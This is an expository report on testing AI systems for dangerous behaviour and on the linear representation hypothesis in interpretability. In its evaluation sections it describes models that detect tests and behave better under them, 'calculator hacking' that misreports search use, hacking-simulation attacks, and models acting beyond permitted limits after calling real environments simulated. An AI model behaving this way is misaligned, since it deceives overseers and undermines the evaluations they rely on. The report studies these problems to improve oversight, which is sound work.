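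It is harder to rule out that the model itself would do better in use than in the test. One approach is to fine-tune it on examples of the dangerous task and measure its performance on held-out examples. A model that still fails after this training is more likely to lack the capability than one that failed when only prompted.

The result is an upper bound only if whatever held the model back on the test tasks also held it back on the training tasks, because otherwise training won't correct it. If the developer has only ten dangerous tasks, and trains on five and tests on five, the training tasks may include nothing like the task that matters most. The training also has to reward better performance, which requires people who can recognise or demonstrate it. That may be hard, because AI agents don't work the way people do. According to Redwood Research, agents checked their score about eight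 times as often as human participants on one set of research tasks. A model trained to copy human demonstrations might do worse than it would with its own approach.

Even with a good training signal, the model may need more examples than the developer has. Redwood Research concludes that the effectiveness of fine-tuning and similar methods is a messy empirical question. A failure after fine-tuning is evidence that the model lacks the capability, but it sets a strict upper bound on what the model can do only if all these conditions hold.

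Fine-tuning is much less useful for measuring propensities, because it changes the model. Fine-tuning a model on a harmful task can show what the original was capable of, but not how often the original would have attempted the task.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Most evaluations record one answer per prompt, so they treat a prompt that would produce a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries the same as one that never would. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. They then use the highest values of p in a small test to forecast the highest values in a much larger deployment.

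They first convert each probability into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score higher than ψ. Among the highest scores, they assume a straight line,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n then gives the score that only one prompt in n should exceed:

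ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. The theory allows three types of tail under fairly general conditions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type.

The line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter twice more, it reaches 5.2 for the worst prompt in 10,000, a chance of about 1 in 180, and 3.9 for the worst in 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 49. The developer can make this forecast without having seen a dangerous answer, but needs access to the model's token probabilities.

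Jones and colleagues tried the method on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two of Anthropic's 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both from before fine-tuning. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

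Across all settings, the tail method's estimates were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, though the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors stayed below 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the tail method tends to overestimate risk, which a developer would prefer to underestimating it.

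Small risks can add up across many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to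 choose actions such as seeking power. The average absolute error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to them may not match its behaviour when it acts freely.

The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, and real ones can involve billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold at that scale but haven't tested it. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which would be false if attackers adapted to the model or users found new uses for it. Their method therefore helps with small samples but doesn't protect against distribution shift.

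### Tests drawn from real use

The most direct way to make test inputs resemble real ones is to take them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers sample conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. The share of replies in which the new model misbehaves is a forecast of how often it will do so after release, which the researchers can later compare with the actual rate.

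They studied about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content covered by this test changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

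Forecasting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. The simulation was more accurate than a naive forecast of no change from the previous model for only 11 of the 20, and it was no more accurate overall. Many rates had hardly changed, so the naive forecast was hard to improve on. Among the 11 rates that had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8.

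The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less than one might expect, at least between successive versions of one product.

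Agents, which run programs and edit files as they work, are harder to simulate. A realistic test needs the files and services that the agent would use, but running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate those systems' responses, with access to a copy of the code and records of past responses. A judge that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

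Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method is still accurate enough to be useful to an independent auditor.

Testing a model on old conversations can reveal only the failures that those conversations provoke. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. This still won't find a failure that depends on a new ability or tool, because the conversations took place before anyone had used it.

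### Models that can tell a test from real use

All these methods fail in the same way if a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to make this distinction. It separates this capability from a model's propensity to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested and to act on the answer. The propensity is harder to measure. The capability alone does not make a test inaccurate, because a model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in real use.

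Suppose instead that a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations as tests, its measured failure rate will be 0.05% and its failure rate in use will be 4.75%, or 95 times higher. This is the same problem as with the Welsh prompts, except that the developer may not know which cue to add to the test.

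Models can often tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. *EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine models scored 0.83, where the score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. For transcripts of agents, the best score was 0.95. *EvalDetectBench* found that the wording of the question and which model produced the transcript both affected these results.

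Williams and colleagues measured the distinction for GPT-5.2 in three ways, using separate copies of the model as judges:

| What the judges looked for | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the transcript is a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Explicit reasoning that this is a test (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

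The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution". Digital Today reported that the judges took 5.12% of conversations in simulated deployments for tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated results were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use.

More capable models may notice subtler differences. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original conversations. The original conversations came from several models, so their rate isn't directly comparable. Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, and Sol 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags after OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model's reasoning showed awareness, so stated awareness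 doesn't explain the improvement. Unstated awareness could still have affected the remaining tasks.

In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be being tested in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of these rates, and because it had only three days for the work, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour provided no substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

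Other developers report similar problems. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model was significant and "not always verbalized". It also reported significantly more verbalised awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model mentioned tests about as often in safety evaluations as in real use, except on jailbreak tests, but cautions that a model that doesn't mention tests may still be aware of them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found this combination in six models. Linear probes on their activations could separate test prompts from real ones, although the models seldom mentioned the difference.

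There is also some evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about tests could make models take fewer covert actions, and removing that reasoning could make them take more. Such a model would look safer in a test than it is.

The bias can also go the other way, because a model may act carelessly if it thinks it is in a harmless exercise. In AISI's hacking simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly infers that the environment is simulated, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits,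 so a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated may still attack real systems.

More realism can remove some of the cues that a model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates cues in the environment, such as an artificial set of files, from cues in the task itself. Evaluators can make the files more realistic. But some of the dangers they test for arise only in high-stakes work that nobody has yet given to such models, so the task alone is a reason to suspect a test. Evaluators also have no real conversations to build a more realistic test from, because the models haven't done this work.

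### Whether empirical methods are enough

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the name "Empiricism is Enough" for an objection based on what testing has achieved. Developers built today's AI systems with almost no theory of how a model's internal structure affects its behaviour on new inputs, and made them reasonably helpful and safe by trying things and keeping what worked. Perhaps the same approach will work for future systems.

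Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the example of the steam engine, which was also developed at first through practical tinkering. But as engineers pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and running engines safely came to require a deeper understanding of thermodynamics. They argue that the same pattern continued with internal combustion engines and nuclear reactors. Advanced AI may likewise create conditions far outside those in its training data.

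The analogy shows that a long record of success is evidence only about conditions like those in which engineers obtained it. This answers anyone who infers from the past success of empirical methods that they will work on any future system. It doesn't show that AI is about to leave the range in which those methods work, or that a theory comparable to thermodynamics exists. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. And even if a theory is needed, it doesn't follow that it must be singular learning theory.

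The history also gives some support to the other side. Engineers learned from accidents and investigations before they had the theory. AI developers can also learn from failures, as long as the failures are survivable.

Boilers are easier to test than language models in two respects. First, pressure is a single number, so an engineer can test a boiler above its working pressure and see how far any new conditions are from those in which it has proved safe. No comparable measure exists for prompts. Second, a boiler responds to pressure in the same way whether or not an inspector is present, while a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. These differences make it riskier to rely on testing alone for AI than for boilers, but they don't show that theory would make up for what testing misses.

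Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much the next model and its uses differ from earlier ones. OpenAI's forecasts show that recent conversations can predict a new model's behaviour when it resembles the last model and people use it for much the same things. Recent conversations are a poor guide to a model that takes on work no model has done before, and waiting to learn from the first failure in such work might be too dangerous.

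## What it means for a concept to be represented linearly

A model's activations might contain warning signs even when nobody can safely test it on the work it is about to do. To find them, researchers need to know how the model represents concepts. Most assume that it represents a concept as a direction in activation space, which is the usual statement of the linear representation hypothesis. People use that name for several claims, and a model can satisfy one of them while violating another.

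### From word arithmetic to activations

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that they could solve analogies by doing arithmetic on word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model learns for individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". This works if the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ by about the same vector as those for "man" and "woman", so that gender corresponds to a direction.

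The method was less reliable than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on a larger one, BATS.

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a stronger claim, the linear subspace hypothesis. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) states it as the claim that all the information a language model has about a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, lies in one linear subspace. If so, removing that subspace would remove all of the model's information about the concept. Successful analogies don't imply the hypothesis, since a model could store gender along one direction and keep more information about it elsewhere.

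Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the hypothesis popular in its present form, which covers a network's activations in general. They separate two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation in terms of features that make sense independently of one another. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, and their directions are W₁, W₂, …, the activation is

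h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The hypothesis is only that a network stores a feature by adding a multiple of one vector to its activations. The feature itself may be complex. For example, a network may need many non-linear steps to detect that a review is sarcastic.

Elhage and colleagues also explain why training might favour this format. A layer mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds the results. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can respond to it in one step, but a feature in another format might take several layers to extract. This makes linear storage plausible, but it doesn't show that a network uses it for any particular feature. According to Lee and colleagues, two new papers used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, and 447 did in 2025.

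### All features or only some

Lee and colleagues use Smith's (2024) distinction between the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, and the weak version, that they represent some features this way.

A safety guarantee would need the strong version. Suppose a developer examined every direction in a model's activations and found none that corresponded to deceiving the user. The developer could conclude that the model doesn't use such a feature only if the strong version were true, because under the weak version the feature might exist in a form other than a direction.

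Even one feature that a network uses but doesn't store as a direction would refute the strong version of the hypothesis, and experimenters have reported several. But whether these are counterexamples depends on what counts as a feature. For example, a network might store the hour of the day as a point on a circle. No single direction gives the hour, but the point's horizontal and vertical positions each have a direction, so someone who treats these positions as the features can still call the representation linear. The circle also lies in a plane, so it fits a version of the hypothesis that allows flat subspaces as well as single directions.

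Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and consider three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, which seems wrong because mixtures such as "cat plus car" would then be features. The second counts only properties that people can understand, which would exclude features that a network discovers before people do. The third, which they prefer, counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also assumes some linearity, because a neuron is itself a direction.

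The weak version is hard to refute for a different reason. It claims only that some features are linear, so one good example makes it true, however many other features turn out not to be. But researchers who cite the hypothesis usually need the specific feature they are studying to be linear.

Evidence about whether one feature is represented linearly doesn't settle the question for another, even if they share a name. Lee and colleagues point out that one study of "gender" tests whether "king" can be turned into "queen", while another looks at stereotypes in sentences about nurses. Evidence also goes out of date, because developers keep replacing language models with new ones trained on different data. Physicists, by contrast, can rely on the universe staying the same while they collect evidence.

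### Subspace, measurement and intervention

"Linear" has several meanings, even for one feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) sets out three and shows how they are related. The theory concerns the end of a language model, where λ(x) is the activation for the text so far and γ(y) is a stored vector for each possible next token y. The model multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the products to get a score for y, λ(x) · γ(y), and then converts the scores into probabilities.

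A concept, in this theory, is something that can differ between two otherwise equivalent words, such as "king" and "queen". Park and colleagues illustrate the three meanings with examples like these:

- In the subspace version, the differences between paired words all point the same way. The step from "king" to "queen" is a positive multiple of the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman".
- In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept. A weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the log-odds that the text is in French and not English.
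- In the intervention version, adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept in the output. After "He is the", the model's preferred next word might change from "king" to "queen".

The intervention must also leave unrelated concepts unchanged. Park and colleagues make this precise by calling two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are causally separable, since English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". Being a mammal and being an animal are not causally separable, because every mammal is an animal. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that a vector that represents gender should steer the model towards female words without affecting any concept that is causally separable from gender. For example, the vector that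 turns "king" into "queen" shouldn't make "reine" more likely relative to "queen".

A linear measurement can detect a concept even when no fixed shift maps each activation to its counterpart. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations. Translating one English sentence into French moves its activation from (−1, 0) to (1, 3), and translating another moves it from (−1, 4) to (1, 1). The sign of the first entry distinguishes the languages. But the two shifts are (2, 3) and (2, −3), so no single direction takes both English sentences to their French versions.

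*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction for image models. It notes that in many modern models a probe can tell the values of a concept apart (linear separability), but that this does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating the concept. It also describes a stricter kind of linearity, in which the vectors for simple concepts add up to the vector for their combination.

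Park and colleagues prove that directions among the word vectors γ are connected to measurement, and directions among the activations λ to intervention. The proofs apply only to the last layer, because they depend on how that layer's activation combines with the word vectors, but Lee and colleagues point out that experimenters usually get their clearest results in the middle layers. The original theory also requires concepts with a natural contrast, such as male and female. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends it to concepts without one, such as whether a text is about an animal.

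### Storing a feature and using it

Lee and colleagues argue that research on the hypothesis often conflates two claims. The first is that the model, as it processes an input, forms a representation of the feature that a linear probe can read from its activations. The second is that later layers use that representation to produce the output. A probe can support the first claim, but supporting the second requires an intervention.

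They propose that every claim about linear representation should name four things: the model, the place in the model, the feature, and the distribution of inputs. Write h(x) for the activation at the chosen place, y(x) for the true value of the feature, and D for the distribution. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and constant b satisfy

average over D of loss(W · h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε,

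where the loss measures how wrong the probe's answer is and ε is the error that the researcher will tolerate. If this holds, the researcher can go on to test use by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed.

For example, a researcher might claim that a model represents, at layer 12, whether a film review is positive, with an error of at most 5% on reviews from one website. A probe with a 3% error on those reviews would confirm the claim. If the best possible probe had a 20% error on reviews written as jokes, that would refute a separate claim about joke reviews, but not the original one. To test whether the model uses the representation, the researcher could change it from positive to negative and see whether the model then predicts a low star rating.

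Each of the four choices can change whether a concept counts as linearly represented. For the choice of feature, Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations predicted poorly whether a square held a black or a white piece, but almost perfectly whether the piece belonged to the player about to move.

For the formula to be informative, the tolerance has to be well below the error of the best constant answer. If only 3% of the texts in D mention a bank, a "probe" that ignores the activation and always answers "no bank" has an error of 3%. With a tolerance of 5%, the formula would count the feature as linearly represented in any model.

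This proposal makes claims testable by making them narrow. Confirming a claim about one layer no longer justifies using a linear method at another layer or for another feature. Lee and colleagues complain that researchers often justify their methods this way. The field still lacks a theory that predicts which combinations of model, layer, feature and data will be linear, so researchers have to check each case.

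The formula averages over D, so it also shares a problem with input-output testing. A probe can meet the tolerance while failing on every input of some rare kind, just as a model can pass a benchmark while failing on every prompt in Welsh.

### Representation vectors and probe vectors

The formula for h and the formula for a probe use different vectors. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the vector that a feature adds to the activation its representation vector, and the vector of weights used to read the feature its probe vector. They divide the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the claim that the activation is a sum of representation vectors, and linear accessibility is the claim that a probe vector can recover each feature's strength to within a small error.

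Suppose that a two-dimensional layer represents "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8). A text about cats, with a little happiness, has 2 units of cat and 1 of happy. Its activation is

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

Reading this activation along the cat direction gives 2.6, which is too high. The extra 0.6 comes from "happy", whose representation vector points partly in the cat direction. Garg and colleagues call this interference.

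The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives the correct answer:

1 × 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.

The probe for "cat" is perpendicular to the happy vector (1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0), so its reading stays the same however happy the text is. The probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to the cat vector and gives a reading of 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 on the happy vector.

The difference between a concept's representation vector and its probe matters for steering. To add one unit of "cat", a researcher should add the representation vector (1, 0). The activation becomes (3.6, 0.8), and the probes read 3 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". If the researcher adds the "cat" probe instead, the activation becomes (3.6, 0.05), and the probes read about 3.56 for "cat" and 0.06 for "happy". The intervention has also removed nearly all the happiness from the text, so someone who saw the output change might wrongly conclude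 that the model associates cats with sadness.

In a space with more dimensions, a feature's representation vector and probe vector can be almost perpendicular. Garg and colleagues prove this with a construction that is easy to follow when the starting vectors are exactly perpendicular. In this version, each feature has its own vector, and there are two further vectors, s and t. All these vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Each feature's representation vector is its own vector plus 3s, and its probe vector is its own vector plus 3t.

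Each probe then recovers its own feature perfectly, with no interference from the others, because s and t are perpendicular. But the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. A feature's representation vector and its probe vector have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. A researcher who compared representation vectors would think that the features were barely distinguishable in the model, even though a linear probe could separate them without error.

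These vectors have a length of about 3.2. Garg and colleagues also prove that if the representation and probe vectors all have lengths close to one and the readings are accurate, each feature's two vectors nearly coincide, and different features have nearly perpendicular vectors. Whether a feature has a single direction therefore depends on properties of the model that researchers have to measure.

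### Changing the coordinates

A change of coordinates also affects the two kinds of vector differently. Suppose a developer doubles the first entry of every activation in the cat example and halves the next layer's weights on that entry. The model's outputs stay the same, but the cat vector is now (2, 0), the happy vector (1.2, 0.8) and the activation (5.2, 0.8).

The representation vectors have changed in the same way as the activations, but the probe has to change in the opposite way. Halving its first entry gives (0.5, −0.75), and the reading is still 0.5 × 5.2 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2. Doubling that entry instead would give (2, −0.75) and a reading of 9.8.

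*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule for how vectors change when an invertible matrix A turns each activation h into Ah. A vector v that researchers add to activations becomes Av, while a probe vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw so that every reading stays the same. Here A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Computers store v and w as lists of the same length, so it is easy to treat them as the same kind of object. Yao and colleagues cite work in which Bhalla and colleagues add both probe vectors and steering vectors to activations and compare their directions by cosine similarity.

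Comparing probe vectors with steering vectors requires an extra assumption about geometry. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probe vectors into steering vectors gives consistent results under every change of coordinates, except the useless rule that always returns zero. Choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, provides a rule, but it is consistent only under changes that preserve those lengths and angles, such as rotations. If only the direction of the result matters, the rule is also consistent under a uniform change of scale.

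Park and colleagues introduced their causal inner product to make this choice in a principled way. It makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Cats and happiness are causally separable, so in the toy layer it would amount to using coordinates in which "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0, 1). The activation becomes (2, 1), and each feature's probe vector equals its representation vector. In a language model's last layer, the causal inner product likewise connects the vectors that measure a concept with those that change it, so researchers can build both probes and steering vectors from pairs such as "king" and "queen". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the corresponding change of coordinates, which does not change the model's output probabilities.

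Park and colleagues found that causally separable concepts in the language model LLaMA-2 were close to perpendicular under their inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such perpendicularity occurs practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Lee and colleagues add that whitening, which rescales a set of vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular. Near-perpendicularity is therefore weak evidence that an inner product reflects the meaning of words.

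The changes of coordinates that leave a model's outputs unchanged differ across parts of the network. In standard attention, the model compares two tokens by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from one and a "key" vector from the other. Transforming all the queries by any invertible matrix doesn't affect the outputs if the keys are transformed to compensate, but it can completely change the cosine similarity between two keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that such a similarity is a property of one setting of the parameters, not of the function the model computes.

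Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a deployed model are real facts about it, because the model has only one setting of the parameters. But anyone who makes a more general claim, for example about how language models represent honesty, has to show that the same geometry appears across seeds and training runs.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions. Superposition is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with each other, and each active feature also produces a weak signal along the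 directions of others.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the networks stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon shows why features need to be rare. Suppose its corners are numbered 1 to 5 in order. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, reading along each of the five directions gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. A neuron that ignores everything below 0.5 would get all five right. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.62. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 would produce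 the same activation, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases from the activation alone.

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs if it stores m features and at most k of them are active at once. The answer depends on how one reads the features. With a suitable non-linear decoder, about k · ln(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every feature's strength exactly. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals that consist mostly of zeros. Linear probes that must be accurate for every combination of up to k features need at least about (k²/ln k) · ln(m/k) dimensions, and about k² · ln m are enough:

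| Features stored (m) | Active at once (k) | Enough for non-linear decoding | Minimum for linear decoding | Enough for linear decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,380 |
| 1 million | 20 | 216 | 1,440 | 5,530 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 184 | 800 | 2,070 |

These figures show how the requirements grow, but they are not actual layer sizes, because the formulas leave out constant factors, some of which depend on the error allowed. Storing a thousand times as many features raises the requirements by only 50% to 60%. Doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the requirement for non-linear decoding but nearly triples the minimum for linear decoding.

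Linear storage can therefore hold a very large number of features, provided that few are active at once. But a layer can also store features as a sum of representation vectors and pack them too tightly for linear probes to recover. If a linear probe fails to recover a feature, the feature may still be linearly represented, and a non-linear decoder might recover it.

The k² arises because interference adds up across active features. Suppose each feature's probe vector equals its representation vector and any two features overlap by at most μ. With k features active, the total interference can reach about kμ, so keeping it below a tolerance ε requires μ to be below ε/k. Random directions achieve an overlap that small in roughly (ln m)/μ² dimensions, which is k² · (ln m)/ε² when μ = ε/k.

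Using separate probe vectors doesn't avoid the problem. Garg and colleagues prove that if a layer has too few dimensions, at least one probe must overlap noticeably with 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so a text with those k features active would push the probe's reading past the tolerance. Adding a threshold and a standard activation function to the probe doesn't change the lower bound, so a single neuron in the next layer is subject to much the same limit as a researcher's probe.

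The missing constants can be large. For a million features with ten active, the random directions in Garg and colleagues' proof need about 22,000 dimensions to keep every error below 0.5. That is just enough to distinguish a feature with strength 1 from one that is absent. Keeping every error below 0.1 takes about 550,000 dimensions. A better choice of directions might need fewer.

That guarantee covers every possible combination of ten features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that a weaker guarantee requires far fewer dimensions. If the features have random directions, and the set of active features is independent of those directions, the number of dimensions needed grows with k · ln m rather than k². For ten active features out of a million, with no other noise, Vompa's formula gives about 1,530 dimensions for a 99%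 chance that every reading is within 0.5 of the true value.

A layer could therefore be large enough for linear probes to work on nearly all combinations but too small for them to work on every one. The directions in trained networks also aren't random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they usually occur together. The overlap helps on ordinary text because each feature strengthens the reading of the other. But in a story about Christmas in July, a probe for December could respond to the word "Christmas" alone, and testing the probe only on ordinary text would not reveal this error.

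## Evidence for and against linear representation

A layer can store a very large number of features as directions, but only experiments can show whether trained networks store them that way.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A disc that encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes to tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, did well. The transformer therefore seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

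Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried different labels on the same network. They trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

| What the probe predicts | Type of probe | Accuracy, from worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 62.2–75.0% |
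| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 63.4–98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 90.9–99.6% |

Always guessing the likeliest content of each square at that point in the game would score 61.8%.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can only add multiples of m and t, so it can't work out the colour even if both numbers have their own directions. It can still find the empty squares. A probe that found all of them and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73% over a whole game, close to what the linear probes achieved.

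Nanda and colleagues also checked whether the network uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they added a vector at each layer to change one disc from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" work even on a single-layer Othello network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board from seven language models trained on the game, so it can be recovered from more than one type of network.

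When a linear probe for a feature fails, a linear probe for a different description of that feature may still work. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. This could be called a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. The experiment with altered boards gives a reason other than taste to prefer "mine" and "yours", because changing activations along those directions changes the network's moves in the predicted way.

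The network's representation of the board doesn't explain all of its behaviour. From about the middle of a game, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may also use simpler rules when few squares are empty.

### Directions that predict and change behaviour

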